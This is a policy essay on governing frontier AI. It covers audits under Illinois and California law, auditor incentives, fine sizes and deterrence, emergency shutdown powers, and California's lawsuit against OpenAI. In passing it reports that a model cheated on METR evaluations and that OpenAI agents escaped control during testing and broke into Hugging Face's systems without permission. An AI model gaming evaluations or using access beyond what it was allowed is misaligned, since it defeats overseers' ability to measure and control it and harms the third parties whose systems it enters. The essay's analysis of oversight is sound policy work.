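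Poorer countries are in the weakest position. Suppose open models trail the leading models by 6 months, and a rich country needs 18 months to secure its hospitals while a poor one needs 48. The rich country is exposed for 12 months and the poor one for 42. A 3-month delay in release cuts the rich country's exposure by 25%, but the poor country's by only 7%. Neither a short restriction nor a general call for resilience solves this problem, because many defences depend on trained staff, reliable public services and institutions that take years to build.

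Some defences protect people across borders. When a software maker repairs a browser, users everywhere can install the update, and a DNA supplier that screens all its orders protects people in countries with no screening law. Donors and developers could focus aid and early warnings on protections of this kind, which don't require each government to build its own. A stolen or downloaded model can spread across borders just as easily, so a developer that decides a release is safe because American or European banks have prepared has considered only some of the people its model could harm.

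## What can an audit verify, and who should choose the auditor?

A bank or hospital that reads a developer's safety report usually has no way to check it. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to pay an outside auditor to check part of what they report. In September 2026, California passed two laws on who may do such work. Both states focus mainly on whether a company follows proper procedures. A competent auditor can determine this fairly reliably, but a company can follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model.

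### Compliance, sound testing and safety

An auditor might ask whether a company followed its safety framework, whether its evaluations were sound, or whether its model is safe enough. To check compliance, the auditor compares the company's records with the text of the framework. Judging the evaluations is harder, because the auditor has to understand how the company ran them and ideally repeat some on the same version of the model. To decide whether the model is safe enough, the auditor also needs a standard of acceptable risk, which the company's records cannot provide.

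Take again the developer that promises to restrict only models that succeed in at least 9 of 10 simulated network attacks. The developer tests a new model with 10 million tokens per attempt, records 5 successes, publishes the result and releases the model to everyone. A compliance auditor would find nothing wrong. Another auditor repeats the test with 100 million tokens, and the model succeeds 7 times. The developer's evaluation was therefore weak, but a better one would not have changed the outcome, because 7 is still below the threshold. If attempts are independent, a criminal who tries twice against a similar network would succeed at least once with a probability of

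1 − 0.3² = 91%

Unless the developer has other strong protections, the model is not safe to give to everyone, even though the developer has kept its promise.

A developer can also miss a deadline without increasing risk. A compliance auditor would have had to consider the evaluations that Anthropic finished three days late, although the delay almost certainly made no model more dangerous.

The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires an audit of compliance with its Section 10, which covers the framework, public reports on new models, summaries of internal-use risk and the ban on misleading statements. Latham & Watkins correctly describes this as a compliance audit, while DLA Piper (2026) less precisely calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. The auditor doesn't have to test the model or judge whether the developer chose sensible thresholds. The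 required audit also doesn't cover the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state, which is in a different section.

The auditor may still be able to criticise weak tests. If a developer promises in its framework to make ten attempts at 100 million tokens each and then uses 10 million, it has broken its framework. But if it promises only "appropriate testing", the auditor has much less to check.

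### Illinois requires audits and California regulates auditors

Illinois lets the developer choose its auditor. The auditor must be competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which are much less developed for AI than for finance. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a voluntary 2023 framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology as the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

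California's Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will approve "independent verification organisations", private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), auditors can choose whether to seek approval, and no developer is required to hire an approved body.

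From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting an audit of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law unless they have registered with the same agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors register mostly by supplying information, such as their certifications, their methods and the laws under which they work. Registration is therefore not proof of competence, and the agency must publish a statement that it is not an endorsement. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.

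On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward, according to Mondaq.

| Step in California | Date in the statute | Date after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the rules for approving verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 May or 1 December 2027 |
| Ban audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

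Mondaq gives both dates for the register. December fits better with its statement that the order moved deadlines by about a year.

According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have allowed a "covered audit" to assess the model itself against an advanced safety standard. The final definition covers only internal controls, processes and systems. An approved organisation can still test a model at the developer's invitation, but neither law requires developers to accept testing.

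California has rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Illinois does require it, though no state body there approves auditors. The Transparency Coalition reports that Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license them.

### Who sees the report, and what follows a bad one?

In Illinois, the full report goes to the developer. It must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

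The act gives these officials only redacted access to the full report, even when they ask for it, although National Law Review describes the full report as going to them. The developer chooses the redactions, and may use them to protect its trade secrets as well as national security. If officials hold an unredacted copy, the act exempts it from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit.

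An unfavorable audit report does not stop a release, and the developer does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The Attorney General can sue a company that has broken its own framework, and a signed report describing the breach would be useful evidence. But an official who sees only the redacted version may not be able to tell how serious the breach was. Giving officials the full report in confidence would largely solve this problem, since the act already requires them to protect other sensitive submissions.

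California's AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited, but not to the state or the public. The report must list deficiencies, possible remedies, and any gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor. Verification organisations approved under SB 813 must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but not on what they found at particular companies.

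A private report can still have some legal effect. If an auditor told a developer that it had not followed its framework, and the developer then publicly claimed that it had, the developer could hardly rely on SB 53's good-faith exception. A developer would avoid this problem by keeping quiet about the audit.

### "Let us back in"

Both states let the audited company pick and pay its auditor. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR testified that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind AB 1405, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asked what they were leaving unsaid to protect their access and contracts, according to Jefferson Public Radio's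 *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

These statements are good evidence of an incentive, but they do not show that any evaluator has hidden a finding. METR published GPT-5.6 Sol's record of cheating even though OpenAI had a contractual right to review the post first. Still, evaluators who want to keep their access may soften a sentence or choose a less awkward question without writing anything false, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

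Both states ban fees that depend on the result, but an auditor paid a fixed $2 million this year can still lose next year's contract by writing a critical report. California's laws expressly allow reasonable payment from the audited company.

The prospect of a job may also influence an auditor. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of completing its audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept such a job while taking part in the audit. It still requires people who were responsible for a subject at the company to wait 12 months before auditing it.

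Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. The Transparency Coalition is more optimistic. It notes that financial auditors put their reputations at stake, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But the firm's collapse came too late to protect Enron's investors, and the loss of an auditor's reputation would help even less after an AI-enabled catastrophe.

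### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing these incentives works comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement for only some of the plants.

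The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half for a reformed system, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors. Under the reformed system, each plant received a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical teams then visited some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

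The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when true emissions were typically higher. Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

The plants in the reformed system also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the variation between plants. This reduction matters more than the improvement in reporting, because accurate reports are useful mainly if they change what companies do. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better incentives for auditors can make regulation more effective.

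The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment gives only limited evidence about how well any one of them would work alone. A government that adopted random assignment without the re-checks could not assume it would get the same result.

### Which parts would work for AI?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to fund a common pool that pays evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Developers could contribute in proportion to their revenue or computing power, so that no auditor's income would depend on pleasing a single developer.

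Random assignment is harder because there are so few auditors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. If a state had three suitable auditors and drew one at random every year, each developer would get any given auditor about one year in three. Auditors would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, especially if they also relied on voluntary access to its models for their own research. Frequent changes would also waste some of the time auditors spend learning how a company's systems work.

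A rough calculation shows why re-checks matter. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $10 million from a developer over five years, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing that income by 50 percentage points. Honesty then costs the auditor $5 million on average. If an auditor that hides a serious breach loses a licence worth $30 million whenever a re-check exposes it, honesty pays when

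chance of a re-check × $30 million > $5 million

so the state would have to re-check more than one audit in six. If the state assigned auditors and paid them from a pool, the $5 million loss would mostly disappear, and much rarer re-checks would be enough. But a state with only three suitable auditors would be reluctant to take away one of their licences, and the auditors would know that.

Re-checks also require something that two teams can measure in the same way. In Gujarat, a second team could measure a plant's emissions and compare them with a legal limit. An AI auditor's findings on compliance are often just as easy to check, such as whether the developer ran the test it promised or restricted access. A second team could also repeat a capability evaluation, provided the developer had kept the same version of the model and recorded the test setup and token budget.

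There is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI system is. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. Two honest auditors who made different choices could therefore disagree by a factor of more than 20, and a state that paid them for accuracy would have to decide whose choice was correct. The state would do better to re-check whether auditors followed a method declared in advance than to reward them for agreeing with one another.

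The small number of developers also makes it harder to detect cheating by auditors. In Gujarat, a pattern of readings just below the limit across many plants was a sign that auditors were cheating. With five large developers and one audit each a year, a regulator would have too few results to see such a pattern, and clean reports could mean either that the companies were careful or that the auditors had hidden problems. The regulator would have to examine individual audits closely instead of relying on statistics.

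### California's proposal to assign evaluators

The recommendations that Newsom's experts published in November would bring California closer to the Gujarat system. The state could revoke the licences of auditors that were not independent or expert enough. The panel also suggested that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer chose their own auditors.

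| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can correct a bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The act names nobody |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer | The developer | A state agency, by withdrawing approval or registration |
| California panel's proposal | Possibly the state | The developer, it seems | The state, by revoking a licence |
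| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Independent teams, by repeating measurements |

Having the state assign auditors would address the most direct conflict of interest, because a developer could not replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one. The main objection is that officials might assign someone who lacked the expertise or could not keep the developer's secrets. That risk seems manageable if the state assigns auditors only from a licensed list, matches them to the subject of the audit, and lets a developer object on specific grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a past security breach.

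CalMatters' account of the recommendations doesn't mention a central pool or repeated audits. It does mention a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, which would help fund CalCompute, a public computing project. The surcharge could weaken the scheme by discouraging developers from buying more than the minimum amount of auditing, if they had discretion over the amount. If the law fixed the amount for each developer, the surcharge would only raise the price. A surcharge on revenue or computing power would raise money without discouraging extra auditing, and some of that money could pay for re-checks.

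Re-checks would need money that the state has not yet budgeted. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That version mainly required the agency to keep a list of auditors and receive complaints about them.

### What auditors need from the company

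Even an auditor with no conflict of interest can miss a lot if the company controls what the auditor sees. Illinois gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. That should be enough to check whether the company kept its promises. But "materials" may not include working access to the model, which an auditor would need to repeat an evaluation.

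In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to use several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and let them keep full editorial control of their findings. Using several groups is especially useful where there is no agreed method of measurement, because readers can compare the results and see how much they depend on each group's choices.

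Developers have legitimate reasons for some limits on auditors, because an auditor with broad access to a frontier model is another possible route for theft, and its notes might help an attacker. Illinois therefore lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises and restrict them from taking notes and from copying or keeping documents. But AB 1405 will require California auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. An auditor that wanted to use the same work in both states would need a secure archive that satisfied both the developer and California law.

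Auditors also need staff to speak freely. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for violating its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to an auditor. The Illinois act's whistleblower section protects covered employees who report serious dangers or violations to state officials, federal authorities, managers or certain colleagues, but it does not list the auditor. Adding the auditor would be a simple improvement.

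### Who has the skills?

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the Illinois bill, thinks developers could use the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. These firms are plausible compliance auditors because they know how to examine records and internal controls. They would probably need specialists to tell whether a hacking evaluation had used too small a token budget. Illinois lets an auditor show competence by having contracted such specialists.

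Licensed accountants and accounting firms that follow their own profession's standards automatically satisfy the independence rules in California's AB 1405. This avoids duplicate regulation, but meeting those standards does not by itself show that an accountant knows how to elicit a model's capabilities.

The independence rules could also exclude some of the best-qualified people. AB 1405 forbids an auditor to evaluate its own work, so a group that helped a developer design its hacking tests could not later audit them. The rule is sensible, but there are only a handful of specialist groups, so a few such projects could leave a developer with almost nobody to hire. The 12-month wait for a company's former staff has a similar effect. Governments could reduce the shortage by funding training and letting accountants check compliance while the specialists focus on evaluations.

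More specialists would not make the tests themselves reliable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that results become more variable as evaluators move from single models to systems of several interacting ones. An auditor can report that a developer used the best available test, but cannot improve the test.

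### When a certificate lowers liability but not risk

SB 813 originally offered developers much more legal protection than the final law does. In July 2025, The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* described the bill as shielding developers from all tort claims (civil claims for harm) over improper or harmful uses of their systems if they complied with the standards of a licensed private regulator. Under the final law, a company's audit to an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq finds the exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

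Even a small reduction in liability can make a developer less careful. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million in damages, and a safeguard that costs $35 million would reduce the expected harm by 40%. The safeguard saves $40 million in damages, so the developer buys it. Now suppose an audit certificate leads courts to reduce damages by a fifth, whether or not the developer has the safeguard. Expected damages fall to $80 million, and the safeguard saves only

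0.4 × $80 million = $32 million

which is less than it costs. The developer buys the certificate and drops the safeguard, so its liability falls while the public's risk rises. This would not happen if the auditor refused to issue a certificate without the safeguard, but a compliance auditor can do that only if the framework or the law requires the safeguard.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a legal requirement, Jefferson Public Radio reports. He says this makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing for show. Both effects are real, and which is stronger depends on the minimum the law sets. A law that specifies the number of attempts, the token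 budget and the access an auditor must have will at least produce a meaningful test, whereas one that requires only a certificate may not.

Courts can limit the harm by asking what the auditor examined. If criminals used the model from the earlier example to break into a hospital, the developer could produce a clean compliance audit as good evidence that it had kept its promise to restrict models once they succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. But the audit would not be evidence that this threshold was reasonable, so a court should not reduce the hospital's damages because of it.

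## How large must a penalty be to change behaviour?

An auditor's finding that a developer broke its own safety framework will change the developer's next decision only if the penalty outweighs what the developer gains by breaking it. The maximum fines in California, New York and Illinois are far too small to do that. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in about every eight minutes. The European Union's maximum is large enough to matter, but only if the developer is reasonably likely to have to pay it. For the largest companies, court orders and restrictions on selling a model are more serious threats than any American state's fine.

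### The deterrence condition

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed how much the public should spend on catching offenders and how it should punish them. Spending on police and courts helps determine the chance that an offender faces punishment, while lawmakers choose its size and form. If a company cares only about money, a fine deters it when

probability of a penalty × fine > gain from breaking the rule

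A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $100. In principle, a government that rarely catches violators can compensate with larger fines, which cost it almost nothing to impose. This works only if the company can pay the fine and the courts are willing to order it.

### What the laws allow, and what counts as one violation

| Law | Maximum fine | Conduct that can lead to it |
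|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | $1 million per violation | Missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, or breaking the developer's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 (phased in over 2027 and 2028) | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same, and failing to have the yearly audit |
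| EU AI Act (fines possible since 2 August 2026) | 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the act's duties, giving wrong or incomplete information, refusing access for an evaluation, or ignoring a request to restrict a model |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases the penalty on the severity of the violation, but does not explain how to count violations. Suppose a developer promises to restrict a dangerous model and then gives everyone unrestricted access for 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million if that counts as one violation, but $30 million in California and $88 million in New York if each day counts as a separate violation.

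A court would have some reason to count a continuing breach of SB 53 as only one violation. Another California AI law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, expressly treats each day as a separate violation, with a penalty of $5,000, but SB 53's penalty clause contains no such rule. The New York and Illinois acts do not specify whether a second breach is a "subsequent" one if the developer committed it before any court had ruled on the first.

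Both acts set a daily penalty for one failure. A large developer that operates a frontier model without a current disclosure statement risks $1,000 a day, in addition to other penalties. For the company with $65 billion in annual revenue, $1,000 is about half a second of revenue.

The main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers. They set no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident, so the state would have to rely on another law.

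Legislators once considered larger fines. SB 53's maximum was $10 million before amendments meant to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to the present $1 million and $3 million. These cuts made little difference to the largest developers, since $30 million is about four hours of revenue for the company in the example.

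The EU's 3% figure is the maximum fine, so the Commission does not need to count days or users to reach it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* reads the 3% as applying to the whole corporate group, so a developer could not lower its maximum fine by putting its models in a small subsidiary. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, and must consider the breach's nature, gravity and duration. The developer can respond to preliminary findings before the decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The typical fine may therefore be well below the maximum.

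### The price of a month's delay

Consider a developer that earns $65 billion a year. Its framework requires safeguards that would delay a new model by a month. Existing customers would mostly keep paying for older models, so the delay would cost only 5% of that month's revenue:

$65 billion ÷ 12 × 0.05 ≈ $271 million

If the developer released the model without the safeguards, it would have a 20% chance of a penalty. The fine must therefore exceed

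$271 million ÷ 0.2 ≈ $1.35 billion

California's maximum for one violation is less than a thousandth of that. The EU's maximum, assuming the same turnover in the previous year, is $1.95 billion, which is enough. But the 5% and the 20% are guesses, and the result depends heavily on both.

| Change to the example | Gain from breaking the rule | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $271 million | $1.35 billion |
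| Half the lost revenue would have gone on computing and other costs | $135 million | $677 million |
| The delay costs 20% of the month's revenue | $1.08 billion | $5.42 billion |
| The delay lasts three months | $813 million | $4.06 billion |
| The chance of a penalty is 5% | $271 million | $5.42 billion |
| The chance of a penalty is 80% | $271 million | $339 million |
| Annual revenue is $10 billion | $42 million | $208 million |

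A maximum penalty of $1 million or $3 million is far too low in every row. If a month's delay costs a developer 5% of a month's revenue, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would deter only developers that earn less than $240 million a year, even if the fine were certain to be imposed. SB 53 fines only developers that earn more than $500 million a year, so its maximum would deter none of them.

A percentage fine avoids this problem because it grows with the company. In the example, the EU's maximum deters a developer of any size if the chance of paying it exceeds about 14%. But Article 101 uses the previous year's turnover, so the maximum lags behind when a developer grows quickly. If the developer had earned only $20 billion the year before, the maximum would be $600 million. At a 20% chance of paying it, the expected fine would be $120 million, less than half of what the developer would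 gain.

Raising California's maximum fine to $1.35 billion without changing anything else would be a mistake. SB 53 enforces whatever a developer writes in its framework, so a much larger fine would give the developer a strong reason to promise less. Large fines work better alongside a minimum standard that the developer cannot lower. Fines should also rise steeply with the seriousness of the breach. If the fine for publishing a document late were as large as the fine for releasing a dangerous model, a developer that had already missed the deadline would have little financial reason to avoid the more serious breach.

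### Inspections and the chance of a penalty

The 20% in the example combines several events. The state might have a 50% chance of learning about the breach, an 80% chance of suing if it does, and a 50% chance of winning:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20%

Inspections would mainly improve the first figure. If they raised it to 90%, the overall chance would be 36% and the fine needed would fall to about $750 million. Clearer frameworks would help the state win, since ambiguous wording, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, gives the developer a plausible defence. If the chance of winning also rose to 80%, the overall chance would be about 58% and a fine of about $470 million would be enough.

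There is good evidence from workplace safety that inspections change behaviour. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The researchers found no evidence that inspections harmed employment, sales or firms' survival.

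Because the regulator chose workplaces at random, the difference probably came from the inspections and not from the kind of firm that attracts inspectors. Fear of a fine may not explain all of it, since an inspector can also point out a hazard that a manager had missed. Both effects could apply to AI. An inspector could check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and whether its monitoring was switched on, and could point out gaps the developer had missed. But nobody will be able to measure whether inspections prevent AI catastrophes in the way they can for workplace injuries, which are common enough to count before and after an inspection.

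Whether the state sues depends partly on politics. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A state that depends on a few companies for revenue has a reason to treat them leniently, but California's attorney general still sued OpenAI.

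### Reputation

A penalty may also cost a developer customers, staff or investors. If this loss follows only when the state imposes a penalty, the condition becomes

probability of a penalty × (fine + reputational loss) > gain

With California's $1 million maximum fine, the reputational loss in the example would have to exceed $1.35 billion, or about 2% of annual revenue, to deter a breach. A loss that large is quite possible if large business customers leave. Journalists or employees may also expose a breach that the state never punishes. If the chance of exposure were 50%, a loss of about $540 million per exposure would be enough. For a large American developer, reputation is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the state fine.

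It is also less reliable than a fine. Customers may care a great deal that a developer's model broke into another company, but hardly at all that the developer used fewer test attempts than it had promised. They also need a better developer to switch to. OpenAI has argued in response to California's lawsuit that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. If customers believe that, they have less reason to switch.

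### Court orders and lost profits

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats the choice between fines, prison and other sanctions as one of the basic questions of enforcement. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, and the company pays them rather than the executive who approved the release.

A court order can directly require a developer to install a missing safeguard, such as monitoring, before it continues. The developer then loses the advantage it gained by skipping the safeguard, however small the fine. Disobeying the order can also bring further punishment. But courts are usually slow, and a month's head start may be over before a judge has reviewed the evidence.

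SB 53 gives employees a limited way to obtain court orders to stop a developer's conduct. According to Mondaq, once an employee shows that a developer probably violated the whistleblower rules, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did. Courts can award legal fees, and an order remains in effect during an appeal. These rules protect people who report dangers, but do not let them sue to stop the release of a dangerous model.

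Courts can also order disgorgement, which makes a company give up its profits from unlawful conduct. This satisfies the deterrence condition only if the company is certain to lose the money or also faces a further penalty. With disgorgement alone, the developer in the example would have a 20% chance of losing its $271 million, so it would still gain about $217 million on average.

### Keeping a model off the market

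Restricting sales can cost a developer much more than a fine. If Europe provides a fifth of the developer's revenue, losing the European market for two months would cost up to $2.17 billion. If the chance of this happening is 20%, the expected loss is about $433 million, enough to outweigh the gain from skipping the safeguards. The loss would be smaller if the Commission withdrew only one model and customers could switch to an older one.

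US senators are negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block the release of models it judges unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers would also have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and could challenge a blocked release in federal court. By 14 September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government would have.

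A government can also penalise a developer by barring it from government contracts. If government customers provide 2% of the developer's revenue, a one-year ban would cost it $1.3 billion, close to the fine the example requires. But a ban would not affect a developer with no government business, and officials may hesitate to exclude a company whose models their own staff depend on. In a RAND report, Mitch and colleagues rated standards tied to federal purchasing as only moderately likely to secure compliance.

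### Emergency shutdown

California's November 2026 report proposes a power for officials to use when waiting for a lawsuit would be too dangerous. CalMatters reports that they could use it when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Large developers would have to show in advance that they could shut down their models.

California does not yet have the power to issue such an order. According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

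Unlike a fine, the power could stop a danger even if the developer was willing to pay any penalty. The limits on it are sensible because a full day's shutdown would cost the company in the example about $178 million in revenue and could disrupt hospitals and other customers that had built the model into their work.

A capability evaluation alone would rarely justify a shutdown. If a model takes over a simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, that is good evidence that the model is dangerous, but not that an attack is imminent. The developer could still be breaking its framework by offering the model without restrictions, and the state would then need an ordinary court order or fine. A shutdown order would also do little about copies that users had already downloaded or criminals had stolen.

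### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Liability, the duty to compensate victims, has an advantage over a fixed fine because the amount owed grows with the harm. The New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue under it, but leaves their rights under other laws intact. If criminals used an AI model to help destroy a hospital's records, the hospital could still sue the developer and try to prove negligence. The act also lets the developer argue that someone else was responsible, such as the criminals or the maker of the vulnerable software.

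For the largest disasters, liability deters too little, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

If a $2 billion safeguard would remove the risk, the public should want the company to buy it, but the company would lose $1 billion by doing so. Raising the damages to $2 trillion would not change its decision, because it already couldn't pay $1 trillion. A fine imposed after the disaster has the same weakness, and paying it could leave less money for the victims.

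Requiring the company to carry insurance would help somewhat, because an insurer that expected to pay claims would demand safeguards or charge more for riskier models. But insurers also have limited assets, and they would need reliable evaluations to set their prices.

Penalising the missing safeguard before any disaster is therefore better than relying on punishment afterwards. In this example, the company gains $1 billion by skipping the safeguard, after allowing for its expected liability. With a 20% chance of detection, a fine of more than $5 billion would deter it, and the company could pay that. If its turnover were $65 billion, the EU's maximum fine of $1.95 billion would deter it only if the chance of paying exceeded about 51%. Inspections and a clear rule about which test results require the safeguard would be particularly valuable here, because the state could then prove a breach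 before anyone is harmed.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its models' July break-in at Hugging Face. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said the models were GPT-5.6 and a more capable model it had not yet released.

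Bonta's two claims rest on general laws, not on SB 53's penalty clause. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the first claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

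Both claims can cover what a developer does inside its laboratory, whereas most public disclosure duties under SB 53 begin when it releases a model. They also allow stronger remedies than SB 53's penalty clause. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices, including through required monitoring and secure test environments.

The civil penalties he requests are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, but even if the court treated each as a violation by both named OpenAI companies, 80 would produce only

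80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If the court instead counted each user OpenAI had misled as a violation, a million users would mean $2.5 billion in penalties for one defendant. The method of counting could therefore matter more than the amount per violation. Unless Bonta persuades the court to use a method like this, the orders he seeks threaten OpenAI much more than the penalties do.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also complained that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI. No court had ruled on either claim when the first news reports appeared. Even if other developers have the same problem, that does not show that OpenAI's testing was safe. An order against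 OpenAI would not bind its rivals, so it would change the industry's behaviour only if they expected the same treatment.

A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded information from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At least eight states had already sued over dangerous medical advice, harm to children and other harm that they attribute to ChatGPT. Florida's complaint accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of putting speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*. These cases could make developers more careful in general, but they do not test whether a company must act on a capability evaluation.

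Reuters reported on 30 September that a Federal Trade Commission official had confirmed an investigation of AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. An investigation can burden companies before any penalty, because they have to hand over documents and may worry about what officials will find in them.

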